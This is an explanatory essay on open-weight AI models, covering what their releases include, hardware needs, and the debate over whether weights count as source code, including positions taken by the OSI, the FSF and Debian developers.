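# Open-weight AI models: their value to research and how they differ from open-source software

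## What is released when a model's weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a neural network acquires in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are open-weight. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed, which means the companies don't release the weights. Users reach these models through a website, an app or an API, which is an interface that lets a program send inputs to a model on someone else's servers and receive outputs.

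People often call open-weight models "open source", a term borrowed from software. Some people reject the label, mainly because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code used to produce them. Researchers also disagree about how much of their work, particularly safety research, requires access to the weights. Both disagreements depend on exactly what a developer releases.

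### The parts of a language model

To train a language model, developers collect data, mostly text from the web, academic papers and code repositories, then filter it and remove duplicates. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network learns by repeatedly predicting the next token. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the process in unusual detail for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion so that the models could handle long documents. They then used post-training, which combines worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, to train the models to follow instructions.

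Training code carries all this out. It feeds batches of tokens through the network, measures how wrong the predictions are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. Even with the code and the data, most people could not afford to rerun the training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which are data-centre chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, excluding the research that went into the recipe.

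During training, the code regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints protect against crashes, but they also let researchers study when something appears in training, which the finished model cannot show. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses them to find when a left-right asymmetry appears in how well a model's internal states predict human brain activity. The researchers used ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the earliest after one billion tokens and the latest after about four trillion, and checked the result on two sizes of Pythia, an older model family from the non-profit EleutherAI. They chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough public checkpoints.

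The final weights are the last checkpoint, published as a set of very large files of numbers. A release may leave out the base model. Alibaba published Qwen 3 32B only in post-trained form, as Ettinger and colleagues note, so outsiders cannot compare it with its base model.

Weights can be used only with other components, including a tokenizer and a description of the model's architecture. The tokenizer converts text into the numbered tokens that the network takes as input. Kimi K3's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. The architecture description specifies which numbers to multiply together and in what order. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and 896 "experts", which are blocks of weights. The network uses only 16 of them for any given token, plus two that it always uses. This design is called a mixture of experts.

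Inference code loads the weights and computes outputs. Writing it for a new architecture can take serious engineering. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind the open-source inference engine vLLM, describes the code they had to write to assemble a conversation into K3's exact token format, manage two kinds of short-term memory, and separate the output into reasoning, answer and tool requests. Developers also improved this code around the model in the usual open-source way. Moonshot had published one of the low-level routines, which an independent developer then sped up for H100s. Within a day, the vLLM team had tested his improvements on newer chips and added them to the engine.

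The files come with a licence that sets the terms of use. Licences range from the short, permissive MIT licence to custom ones such as the Kimi K3 License.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Developers release these parts in three common combinations.

| Part | Closed (Claude, GPT) | Open-weight (Kimi K3) | Fully open (Olmo 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No | No | Yes |
| Training code | No | No, apart from some infrastructure code | Yes |
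| Intermediate checkpoints | No | No | Yes |
| Final weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tokenizer | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture description | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inference code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Terms | Terms of service | Kimi K3 License | Licences for weights, code and data |

Researchers who want to trace a behaviour back to the training data need a fully open model, and these are currently much smaller than the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has almost ninety times as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B does roughly match Qwen 3 32B, a model of similar size, on the benchmarks that Ettinger and colleagues ran. It does better on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9) and worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (57.5 against 67.3).

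Many releases are neither fully closed nor fully open. To account for them, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face proposed a scale with six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also calls the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy". It adds that "downloadable" itself covers a range, since the risks and benefits depend on which components a developer includes. Nvidia's Nemotron models are the standard example of an intermediate case. In the lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert, who helped build OLMo, places them partway along the scale because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the training data.

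A single model can also move along the scale. Kimi K3 was available only through Moonshot's apps and API from 16 July 2026 until 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, published the weights on 25 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to cybersecurity risk.

A permissive licence does not imply that much has been disclosed about a model. Z.ai released its earlier GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, but *GLM-5 Scales Up* lists the training data and method as undisclosed.

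### Source code, compilers and executables

Source code is the text in which programmers write and change a program, in a language such as C or Rust. It contains names that people chose for the quantities involved, comments on why a step is there, and a division into files and functions that a newcomer can follow. A processor cannot run this text directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into numeric instructions for a particular kind of processor and writes them to a file, the executable. This removes the comments and usually most of the names, and the compiler may reorder steps to make them faster. (Some languages, such as Python, usually skip the separate executable, and another program works through the source as it runs.) Anyone with the executable can run the program, but a programmer who wants to change it would normally edit the source and compile again. Young (2026)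 explains in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* that this is why the free-software movement of the 1980s and 1990s made access to source code its basic demand. The movement wanted users to be free to run, study, modify and share programs, and studying and modifying are hard without the source.

### How much memory the weights need

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that do the computing. The size is easy to estimate:

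memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter takes about 14 GB. A 16 GB gaming graphics card can just hold that, and a 24 GB card leaves ample room for the working memory, which grows with the length of a conversation. Quantization, which stores each parameter at lower precision, shrinks the files. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes 3.5 GB and runs on an ordinary laptop, usually with some loss of quality. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset to change the model's behaviour) can take several times more memory than running the model, because the usual method keeps extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts.

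Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in a 4-bit format. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 TB, but the published files total 1,560.94 GB, according to Spheron, a cloud-computing vendor. A little over half of the difference is probably scaling factors, since the format adds one byte for every block of 32 weights. The rest probably comes from layers that Moonshot left at higher precision. K3's mixture-of-experts design uses only 104 billion parameters for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token needs different ones.

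No single chip comes close to holding this. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the deployment guide for another open-source inference engine, gives the options for Nvidia hardware:

- eight B300s, the newest of these chips, in one server
- sixteen B200s or H200s, across two servers
- thirty-two H100s, across four servers

K3 needs 32 H100s, although twenty, at 80 GB each, would nominally hold the files. The inference code splits the layers evenly across chips, so the number of chips has to divide both K3's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. Hyperstack, another vendor, points out that 32 is the only number that works with 80 GB cards. Its setup cost $64 an hour at spot prices, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. These are minimum configurations. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service.

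Anyone can download K3, but fewer people can run it than can run a 7-billion-parameter model. A university group could rent the hardware for an afternoon's experiment, but few groups could keep the model running all year. Companies such as Fireworks and Together host open-weight models and sell access by API, so customers don't need their own hardware. Those customers generally see only inputs and outputs, much as with a closed model.

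### From LLaMA to GLM-5.3

Developers had published weights before 2023, but most accounts of the current period start with Meta's LLaMA.

- February 2023: Meta releases LLaMA, with up to 65 billion parameters, at first to researchers who apply for it. The package contains weights and inference code, under terms that exclude commercial use.
- July 2023: Llama 2 follows.
- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.
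- August 2025: OpenAI, whose main models remain closed, publishes two gpt-oss models.
- February 2026: Z.ai publishes GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters.
- July 2026: Moonshot publishes Kimi K3, about 43 times the size of the largest LLaMA.
- August 2026: Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3.

The four models listed for 2023 in Lambert's longer timeline come from Meta and the French company Mistral. From 2025 on, every entry except gpt-oss is Chinese.

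How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on how the gap is measured. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months, based on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not clearly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of resamplings of the benchmark data. If the open model's own score must be higher, the lag is six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

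Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out after that period ended. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Front-end coding is only one kind of task, and Moonshot acknowledges in its launch post that K3 trails both models overall. The newest figure on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, from October 2026, covers only cyber capabilities. On that measure, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

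Four months may be too low. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, included two benchmarks that developers could not have trained on when it evaluated DeepSeek V4, and it found a lag of about eight months. That result is for one model rather than the best open model on each date, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Four to eight months seems a fair estimate for the first half of 2026. All of these estimates measure the lag behind closed models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies do not always release their strongest ones.

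## How weights compare with source code and with executables

People who object to calling open-weight models "open source" often compare the weights to an executable. *Open weights are not open source*, a developer's blog post about compressing Google's Gemma 4, says that calling such a model open is like calling an executable open because you can run it. On this view, Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 is like a software company giving away a program while keeping the source code private.

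### Two build processes

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, set out the parallel in *Software 2.0* (2017), well before the current argument about language models. He wrote that training "compiles the dataset into the binary" ("binary" is another word for an executable). The two processes run as follows:

- software: source code → compiler → executable → processor → output
- model: data and training code → training run → weights → inference code → output

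Karpathy considers a neural network's source code to be its dataset and architecture, and most of the programming to be collecting and correcting data. When a network fails on some rare case, its developers add examples of that case and train again.

Compiling and training work differently, though. Each statement in source code has a defined meaning, and the compiler translates it into instructions that carry it out, so the source determines what the program does. Training searches for weights that fit the examples, and a great many settings would fit about equally well. The examples do not determine which of these the search will reach, or how the network will respond to inputs unlike any in the data.

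People want source code so that they can read it, rebuild the program from it, change one behaviour, compare versions, merge contributions from many people, and check that a published file was built from the stated inputs. Someone who has only an executable can do little of this.

### Changing one rule and changing one disposition

Suppose a small quiz program for schools has a rule that gives students the point whenever they dispute a mark. A programmer who wants to remove it searches the source for "disputed" and finds this line:

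`if (disputed) return true;`

The programmer deletes the line, rebuilds the program in a few seconds and runs the tests. The rules for scoring, timing and saving results are in other lines, which haven't changed.

Suppose a school uses a language model as a tutor, and the model tends to give in when a student insists that a wrong answer is right. The model's developer cannot fix this by deleting a line of code. The developer can print any of the model's billions of weights, and the architecture description shows which layer and matrix each one belongs to, but a single weight means nothing by itself. The tendency depends on many weights at once, and the same weights also affect arithmetic, spelling and politeness. Researchers can find out some of what goes on inside a network, but the results are partial and look nothing like source code.

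An executable is easier to read than a model's weights. Its bytes encode instructions that a disassembler program can list, and the processor's manual defines what each instruction does. A patient engineer with only the quiz program's executable could probably find the instruction that awards the disputed point and overwrite it.

The tutor's developer can fine-tune the model instead. This means writing, say, a thousand conversations in which a tutor politely holds firm against a wrong answer, and training the model further on them. In the simplest version, each training step changes every adjustable weight *w* slightly:

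new *w* = *w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*

Here L measures how badly the model predicts the new conversations, ∂L/∂*w* is the rate at which L would rise if *w* rose, and η is a small step size. L covers only the thousand conversations, so nothing in the formula preserves the model's other behaviour. Mixing in other examples or penalising large changes helps, but developers still can't list in advance what else will change. The tuned tutor might also stick to its answer when the student is right, or argue about matters of taste. Developers have to test for such side effects, and they can test only for those that someone has thought of.

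Alternatively, the developer can remove or rewrite training texts in which people give in to bad arguments, and then retrain the model. This requires the data, the training code and a great deal of computing power, and it may not be obvious which texts among trillions of tokens caused the habit.

Some changes to a model are better made by retraining it on different data, and others by further training the finished weights. In *Back to basics* (2025), a thread of reader comments on the Linux news site LWN, a programmer posting as danielthompson suggests that misogyny is better removed by filtering the training data than by trying to train it out of finished weights. A model that knows too little about some group of people might need only additional training. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, lists other changes that weights alone don't allow, such as removing everything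 that came from Reddit, or training a legal model without common-law material so that it doesn't confuse common law with statute. Fine-tuning can add to or suppress what a model learned from such texts, but it can't produce the model that would have existed without them.

### Comparing and merging versions

Programmers compare two versions of a program with a tool that shows which lines changed, usually next to a note explaining why. For the quiz program, it would show one deleted line. Comparing two executables is messier because one deletion can shift everything after it, but specialised tools can still match up the functions and show which instructions differ.

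Subtracting one version of a model from another is easy because each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. If the developer adjusted the whole model, however, nearly all the weights will have changed slightly, and the result is another file of billions of numbers. Developers can use this file to find which layers changed most, but not to tell how the model's behavior changed, such as whether a tutoring model has stopped giving in to students. They therefore mostly compare versions by running both on the same questions.

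Weights differ most from executables in how they can be merged. If one programmer edits the quiz program's scoring and another edits its timer, version-control software combines their work and warns them if they changed the same line. Developers routinely merge two sets of weights by averaging them, which works at least when both descend from the same checkpoint. Averaging two executables would not produce a working program. Ettinger and colleagues split one stage of Olmo 3's training into two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, merged the resulting models, and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoint.

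The evaluations were necessary because averaging weights is much cruder than merging code. If one contributor has taught the tutor to hold firm and another has improved its French, the average might do both well or both poorly, and no software will report a conflict. Contributors can combine their work more reliably in the data and the inference code. Karpathy imagined an equivalent of GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, in which the repositories would be datasets and each contribution would add or correct labels. The developer of an open-weight model keeps its training data private, but outsiders can work together on the code around the weights, as they did for Kimi K3.

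### What it costs to retrain a model

Rebuilding the quiz program takes seconds, and even a web browser takes only hours on one good computer. Rebuilding a language model means training it again, and Olmo 3 is a fair example of how much computing that takes. Its training ran for 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which comes to about 1.376 million GPU-hours, or 157 years on a single chip. That total is slightly too high, because the first nine and a half days used only half the cluster. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the same figure for Olmo 3, and about 6 million hours on the newer H200 chips for Apertus-70B, another fully open model with just over twice as many parameters.

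Some changes require repeating only part of the training run, much as build tools recompile only the parts of a large program that depend on an edited file. Developers can do this by restarting from an intermediate checkpoint. If the tutor's habit comes from post-training, its developer can go back to the base model and redo only the later stages, which took about nine days for Olmo 3. The developer would also have to repeat almost all of the 47 days of base training if the habit comes from the general text used at the start.

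Fine-tuning takes far less compute. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on worked examples in four parallel runs, each with a different step size and each using 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Each run used 9,216 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the total. Those examples covered a broad range of tasks, so fine-tuning on a thousand tutoring conversations would need much less.

A small model can be hard to rebuild too. GNU Backgammon is a free program that chooses its moves with a small neural network. Stefano Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist at Télécom Paris, tried to retrain the network and described his attempt on a mailing list of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a version of Linux. He obtained what he was told were the training program and the data, some of it through links that people sent him privately, but he couldn't get the program to run. The first obstacle was that all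 the code was in Python 2, an obsolete version of the language. Old source code can stop working in the same way, but maintainers notice because they have to rebuild their programs regularly. Once a network has been trained, its developers may have no reason to run the training code again.

### Why retraining gives different weights

A second training run with the same data, code and settings will usually produce different weights. Some of the causes are easy to remove. Training code starts from random weights and shuffles the data, but a programmer can fix the "seed" used to generate the random numbers, so that both runs have the same starting weights and data order.

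Arithmetic is harder to control. Computers store most fractions and large numbers approximately, so the order of addition can change a sum. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting first gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and in some common training routines each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The finishing order varies from run to run, so the rounding does too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's open-weight model, identifies this as a typical reason why training runs differ.

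These differences are tiny at first, but they can grow over hundreds of thousands of training steps because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in this way end in meaningfully different models, and a retrained model gets some examples wrong that the original got right. Fine-tuning has the same problem on a smaller scale. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) warns that a repeat run with the same seeds will reproduce the data exactly but may not reproduce every weight.

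In the tutor example, suppose the developer edits the data, retrains, and finds that the new tutor holds firm but has become worse at fractions. Either the edit or the rounding may have caused the decline. To find out which, the developer would need to train several times with the edit and several times without it, paying for a full training run each time. By contrast, when a programmer deletes a line of source code and the program starts to malfunction, the cause is rarely in doubt.

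Engineers can remove these differences with enough work. DeepSeek's engineers gave each processor its own running total, then added the totals in a fixed order. They report that their methods make training deterministic with little loss of speed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model, partly by recording and replaying the random choices made in training. Exact repetition generally still requires the same type of chip and the same software versions. It also requires the training data, so DeepSeek's work is of little use to outsiders who lack that data and want to rebuild its models.

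### Checking where a file came from

A programmer who downloads the quiz program as an executable might wonder whether it was built from the published source, since someone with access to the build server could have added other code. Hatta explains how free-software projects, including Debian, address this with "reproducible builds", in which anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets the same file, bit for bit. If several people independently build a file identical to the download, the download matches the source. Making builds reproducible takes work because compilers often write details such as the build time into their output.

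Nobody can reproduce a typical open-weight model from its inputs, because its developer hasn't described them in enough detail to repeat the training. For a fully open model the inputs are available, but repeating the training is expensive, and rounding differences can prevent an exact match. Hatta proposes two looser tests. One is to agree in advance how far a rebuilt model may differ from the original. The other is to repeat only parts of the training. For example, a checker could start from one published checkpoint, train on the next stretch of data, and see whether the result is close enough to the following checkpoint.

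Other researchers have tried to reduce the work of checking. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) looks for ways a developer could prove to someone else which data produced a set of weights. In one method, the developer commits to a random seed in advance. Another uses the fact that models briefly fit recently seen data unusually well, which helps show whether a given text was in the training set. In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat. However, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the method doesn't work when the data aren't fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning, which now makes up a substantial part of post-training. The developer also has to show the checker the data, the code and the weights.

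*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which the developer records rounding decisions and an auditor uses the record to repeat the training on different hardware. The record takes up a lot of storage, and the method slows training. The researchers had not yet adapted it to training spread over many machines, which is how developers train every large model.

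### The case against the comparison

Fine-tuning is a strong argument that weights are not like an executable. The bytes of an executable are just as visible as the weights of a model, but no calculation tells an engineer which bytes to change to get a desired behaviour, and changing one at random will often crash the program. For weights, that calculation exists and standard software performs it, so anyone with enough memory and some examples can push a model towards a new behaviour without understanding how it works inside.

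Even developers who have all the data and code often start from the weights. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues made Olmo 3.1 Think by continuing their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 8% of the original total. A software company that worked like this would be patching its own executable instead of editing the source. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, reports that some developers regard training as equivalent to compilation, while others answer that models can be fine-tuned without the original data.

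I think the second group is right about a large class of changes, though not about all of them.

Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base models from scratch on a new dataset, with twice the context window of OLMo 2, because changes that deep are hard to make to a finished model. Russ Allbery (2025), who used to maintain GNU Backgammon, gives evidence both for and against treating weights as source code. He told the Debian list that he had often patched the program's ordinary source code but had never considered editing the training data and "recompiling" the network. In a later message, he nevertheless rejected the idea that weights are source. He wrote that they suffice for some changes, but that he can't examine them to learn how the model was built.

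Another objection is that weights do nothing without a separate program. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes them as "just numbers", which suggests they are more like an audio file than a program. An LWN editor responded to this argument in the site's comments, saying that people use a model to accomplish a task, such as transcribing speech, whereas an audio file is merely content. That seems right, but the objection still counts against the word "executable", which suggests a file that is ready to run. When Google released small helper models to speed up Gemma 4, the developer behind *Open weights are not open source* found that the standard version of llama.cpp, a popular inference program, rejected them, so he had to find an unfinished branch of a different version.

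The weights do not fully determine the output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the same weights, prompt and software can give different answers on different types or numbers of GPU, even when the model always picks the most likely token. Rounding causes these differences.

The most fundamental objection is that the developer has no written account of the model's behavior to withhold. A company that sells an executable still has the names and comments that the compiler discarded, but nobody ever wrote down the tutor's habit of giving in. Someone who obtained all of the tutor's training data would have a huge collection of web pages, papers and code, with no description of the tutor.

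*Adaptive Neural Compilation* (2016) shows what weights truly equivalent to source code would look like. It translates a ten-line program into a matrix of weights, with one row per line, so a reader could recover the program from the weights. Further training could then teach the network a different algorithm that scored better on the paper's measure, after which the original program no longer described the network.

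This objection shows that training data are a poor match for source code. But developers who withhold the data still withhold something of value, because the data are needed to rebuild a model, trace a behaviour to its origin or remove a source. Training data could also become less important. Another commenter on LWN, posting as farnz, suggests that people may one day edit weights directly and use training data only to get a model started. He cites Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made a model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. However, Anthropic did this by amplifying an internal signal while the model ran, without changing the stored weights.

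### Firmware and bytecode

Firmware, the software inside a device such as a Wi-Fi card, is in some ways a closer comparison. Manufacturers often supply it as an opaque file that an open-source driver loads into the device. Similarly, an open-source inference engine can load Kimi K3's weights. Volunteers can improve the engine, but they didn't make the weights and can't rebuild them. However, anyone can fine-tune weights and run them on many kinds of hardware, whereas firmware usually works on one device, and many manufacturers add a digital signature so that the device rejects altered versions.

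Bytecode runs more like weights than an ordinary executable does. A Java compiler turns source code into bytecode, a set of instructions for an imaginary processor, and a separate program carries them out on a real machine. Weights also depend on a separate program and move easily between machines. But bytecode keeps much of the source's structure, often including names, so software can turn it back into fairly readable source code. It also spells out the program's steps, whereas a language model's weights are numbers used in steps that the inference code supplies.

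### Where "executable" is accurate

| Property | Executable | Weights | Is the comparison accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Tools can list the instructions | Single numbers have no meaning by themselves | Too generous to weights |
| Rebuilding | Impossible without the source | Impossible without the data and training code | Yes, though retraining costs far more than compiling |
| Changing one behaviour | Slow work by hand, but precise | Standard tools, with uncertain side effects | No |
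| Comparing versions | Tools can show the changed instructions | Subtraction shows how much changed, but not what it does | Partly; weights are harder to interpret |
| Merging contributions | Not practical | Averaging related models often works, but needs testing | No |
| Checking the origin | Needs the source and a reproducible build | Needs the data, the code and controlled arithmetic | Yes |

An open-weight model is like a "distributable executable" in that the recipient lacks the means to rebuild the file or check where it came from. However, weights are much easier to adapt than any ordinary executable. A fully open release such as Olmo 3 supplies most of what is needed to rebuild the weights and check their origin, but its weights are no easier to read than Kimi K3's.

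## How free-software bodies, licences and laws classify open weights

Long before anyone published a language model, the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel and many other programs, defined source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that decides which licences to approve as open source, uses almost the same words in clause 2 of its Open Source Definition. That clause also rules out deliberately obscured code and intermediate forms, such as the output of a translator.

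The test depends on which form of a work people use to change it, whether or not that form is easy to read. For a logo, that is usually the designer's layered drawing rather than the exported image. Weights are hard to classify because developers, including the Olmo 3 team, start from the weights for some changes and from the data for others.

The GPL requires anyone who distributes a compiled program to supply the source as well, but the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences do not. A company can publish an executable under the MIT licence and keep the source private, and Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5. A model can therefore have an open-source licence without being open source in the OSI's sense. If weights were released under the GPL, anyone who fine-tuned the model and published the result would have to supply the preferred form for modification, but it is unclear whether that would be the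 new weights, the fine-tuning examples, or the original training data, which the fine-tuner never had.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The OSI ran a public drafting process to decide what the preferred form is for an AI system, and in October 2024 it published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The definition applies the free-software movement's four freedoms to AI, so anyone may use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable, a developer has to supply three things on open terms:

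- **Data information:** a description of the training data that would let a skilled person build a "substantially equivalent" system
- **Code:** the complete source code for filtering the data, training the model and running it, including the settings
- **Parameters:** the weights, and possibly checkpoints from important stages of training

Developers can call weights "Open Source weights" only if they also release the data information and the code used to produce them. Kimi K3 does not qualify, whatever its licence permits, because Moonshot AI published neither the data information nor the full training code.

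The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes, and developers must share only one of them: data that anyone may lawfully copy and pass on. They must say where to get data that is public but not theirs to redistribute, and data that is for sale. They must describe data that nobody can share, such as patient records, in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The FAQ is stricter about sharing than the definition, which requires a list of the publicly available data and its locations but doesn't clearly require the developer to supply a copy.

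One of the OSI's reasons for not treating training data as source code is that people write the Linux kernel and can read and reliably rebuild it, whereas a language model picks up behaviour in training that its developers often can't explain or reproduce. That is true, but the preferred-form test doesn't require source to be readable, and programmers called their code source long before they could rebuild executables bit for bit.

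The OSI's claim about practice is more relevant to the test. The OSI says that AI researchers do not necessarily use the training data when they modify a trained model, and that volunteer groups in the drafting process rated the training and data-processing code as more important than the data. This describes fine-tuning well, but not changes that require retraining.

The remaining reason is that a rule requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to what the OSI calls a tiny niche, because privacy and copyright law often allow a developer to train on data but not to share it. That may be a good reason for a looser rule, but it doesn't show that the data isn't source.

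The FAQ also explains why the definition covers training code even though the Open Source Definition never required an open-source compiler. Compilers follow common standards, so a programmer can usually replace one with another. Training code has no such standard, and an outsider without the code could not repeat the training.

During drafting, volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The last three had MIT or Apache 2.0 licences, so they failed because components were missing. The OSI describes these results as part of the drafting, not as certifications, and it doesn't review individual models.

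### Critics who consider the data to be the source

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, called the definition "terrible" in a November 2024 blog post. He wrote that training data is a neural network's source code because the data programs the network, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The OSI rejects this claim in its FAQ, in almost the same words. Schneier accepted that some models can't be released with their training data, and suggested calling those "open weights".

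The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, took a similar position in October 2024. It said it could not call a machine-learning application free unless all the training data and the scripts for processing it gave users the four freedoms. It accepted that a developer might have good moral reasons to withhold personal medical data, and that using the resulting application might be excusable. It would still call the application non-free.

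The foundation and the OSI agree that a hospital may have to keep its patients' records private, but they disagree about whether a system trained on such records should qualify for the label. The OSI wants open-source AI to exist in medicine, while the foundation would rather admit that a useful system falls short of the standard. A message on the Debian list points to two websites, one for the original Open Source Definition and one for a separate Open Weight Definition, which other opponents of the OSI's approach set up to stress that weights without training data are not open source.

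*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) lists the components of a release and sorts models into three classes, which avoids having to choose one cut-off. The lowest, Class III or "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation such as a model card. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, evaluating and running the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the datasets, the code for preparing them and the intermediate checkpoints. Each component also needs a suitable open licence, so files published under restrictive terms don't count. The OSI used the framework's list of components in drafting its own definition, but set a single threshold.

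### Debian's debate about model weights

Debian has to classify open weights in practice, because its developers decide which packages enter "main", the part of the archive that makes up the official system. Everything in main has to meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines, from which the OSI derived the Open Source Definition. Programs that are free but need non-free components go into "contrib", and other software that Debian may legally distribute goes into "non-free".

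Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, calls AI models with a free licence but hidden training data "ToxicCandy". He wrote on the Debian list in October 2024 that his view of them had barely changed in six years. In April 2025 he proposed a general resolution, a vote open to all Debian developers. Eight other developers seconded his Proposal A, which appears in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025). Under the proposal, a model released "without original training data or program" would not meet the guidelines even if its licence did, and so could not enter main. The proposal left open whether such models could go into non-free.

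This would have excluded DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5, as well as many small models for tasks such as speech recognition. In an appendix to his proposal, Zhou acknowledged that almost no useful existing model could enter main, and that Debian might look too conservative. He also wrote that in the early days of free software, one programmer could write a program and define it as free, but volunteers today can't afford to train a large model that meets their own definition.

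Developers disagreed even about what the proposal required. According to a comment on LWN by geofft (2025), *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, Ian Jackson read it as requiring the training data and code to be in main. Zacchiroli had not assumed this, and asked whether Debian could refer to data hosted elsewhere. The commenter added that the text was unclear about training data that anyone can read but whose licence bars commercial use, which Debian could not put in main.

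Three developers drafted alternatives:

- **Free data and repeatable training.** Glaser (2025), in *Counter-Proposal*, wanted every work used in training to be available under a free licence. Debian would either train the model while building the package or be able to repeat the training and get an effectively identical model. Slight differences in the file would be acceptable.
- **Practical modification.** Sam Hartman would have accepted whatever form the model's own developers use to change it. This could be the training data, a base model with the fine-tuning data, or in some cases just the weights and the fine-tuning tools. The developers could not keep a better form to themselves.
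- **Data information as source.** Mahinovs (2025), in *Draft: Proposal Alternative*, followed the OSI. He treated the description of the data as the source code and the data itself as an intermediate product. If retraining was too expensive, the model would also have to be practical to modify directly.

Glaser's draft also covered the output of generative AI, not just weights. It treated that output as derived from the training data, so code written with a non-free model's help could not enter main. The LWN commenter thought this hugely impractical, since Debian would have to find out whether any contributor to thousands of outside projects had used a coding assistant.

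Wouter Verhelst (2025) argued that training data counts as source because nobody can build the model without it. Debian has long promised that everything it ships will be free, including data, and it also wants anyone to be able to rebuild its packages. He concluded that Debian would have to give up both goals to accept models without their data, and said he might leave the project if it adopted the OSI's position.

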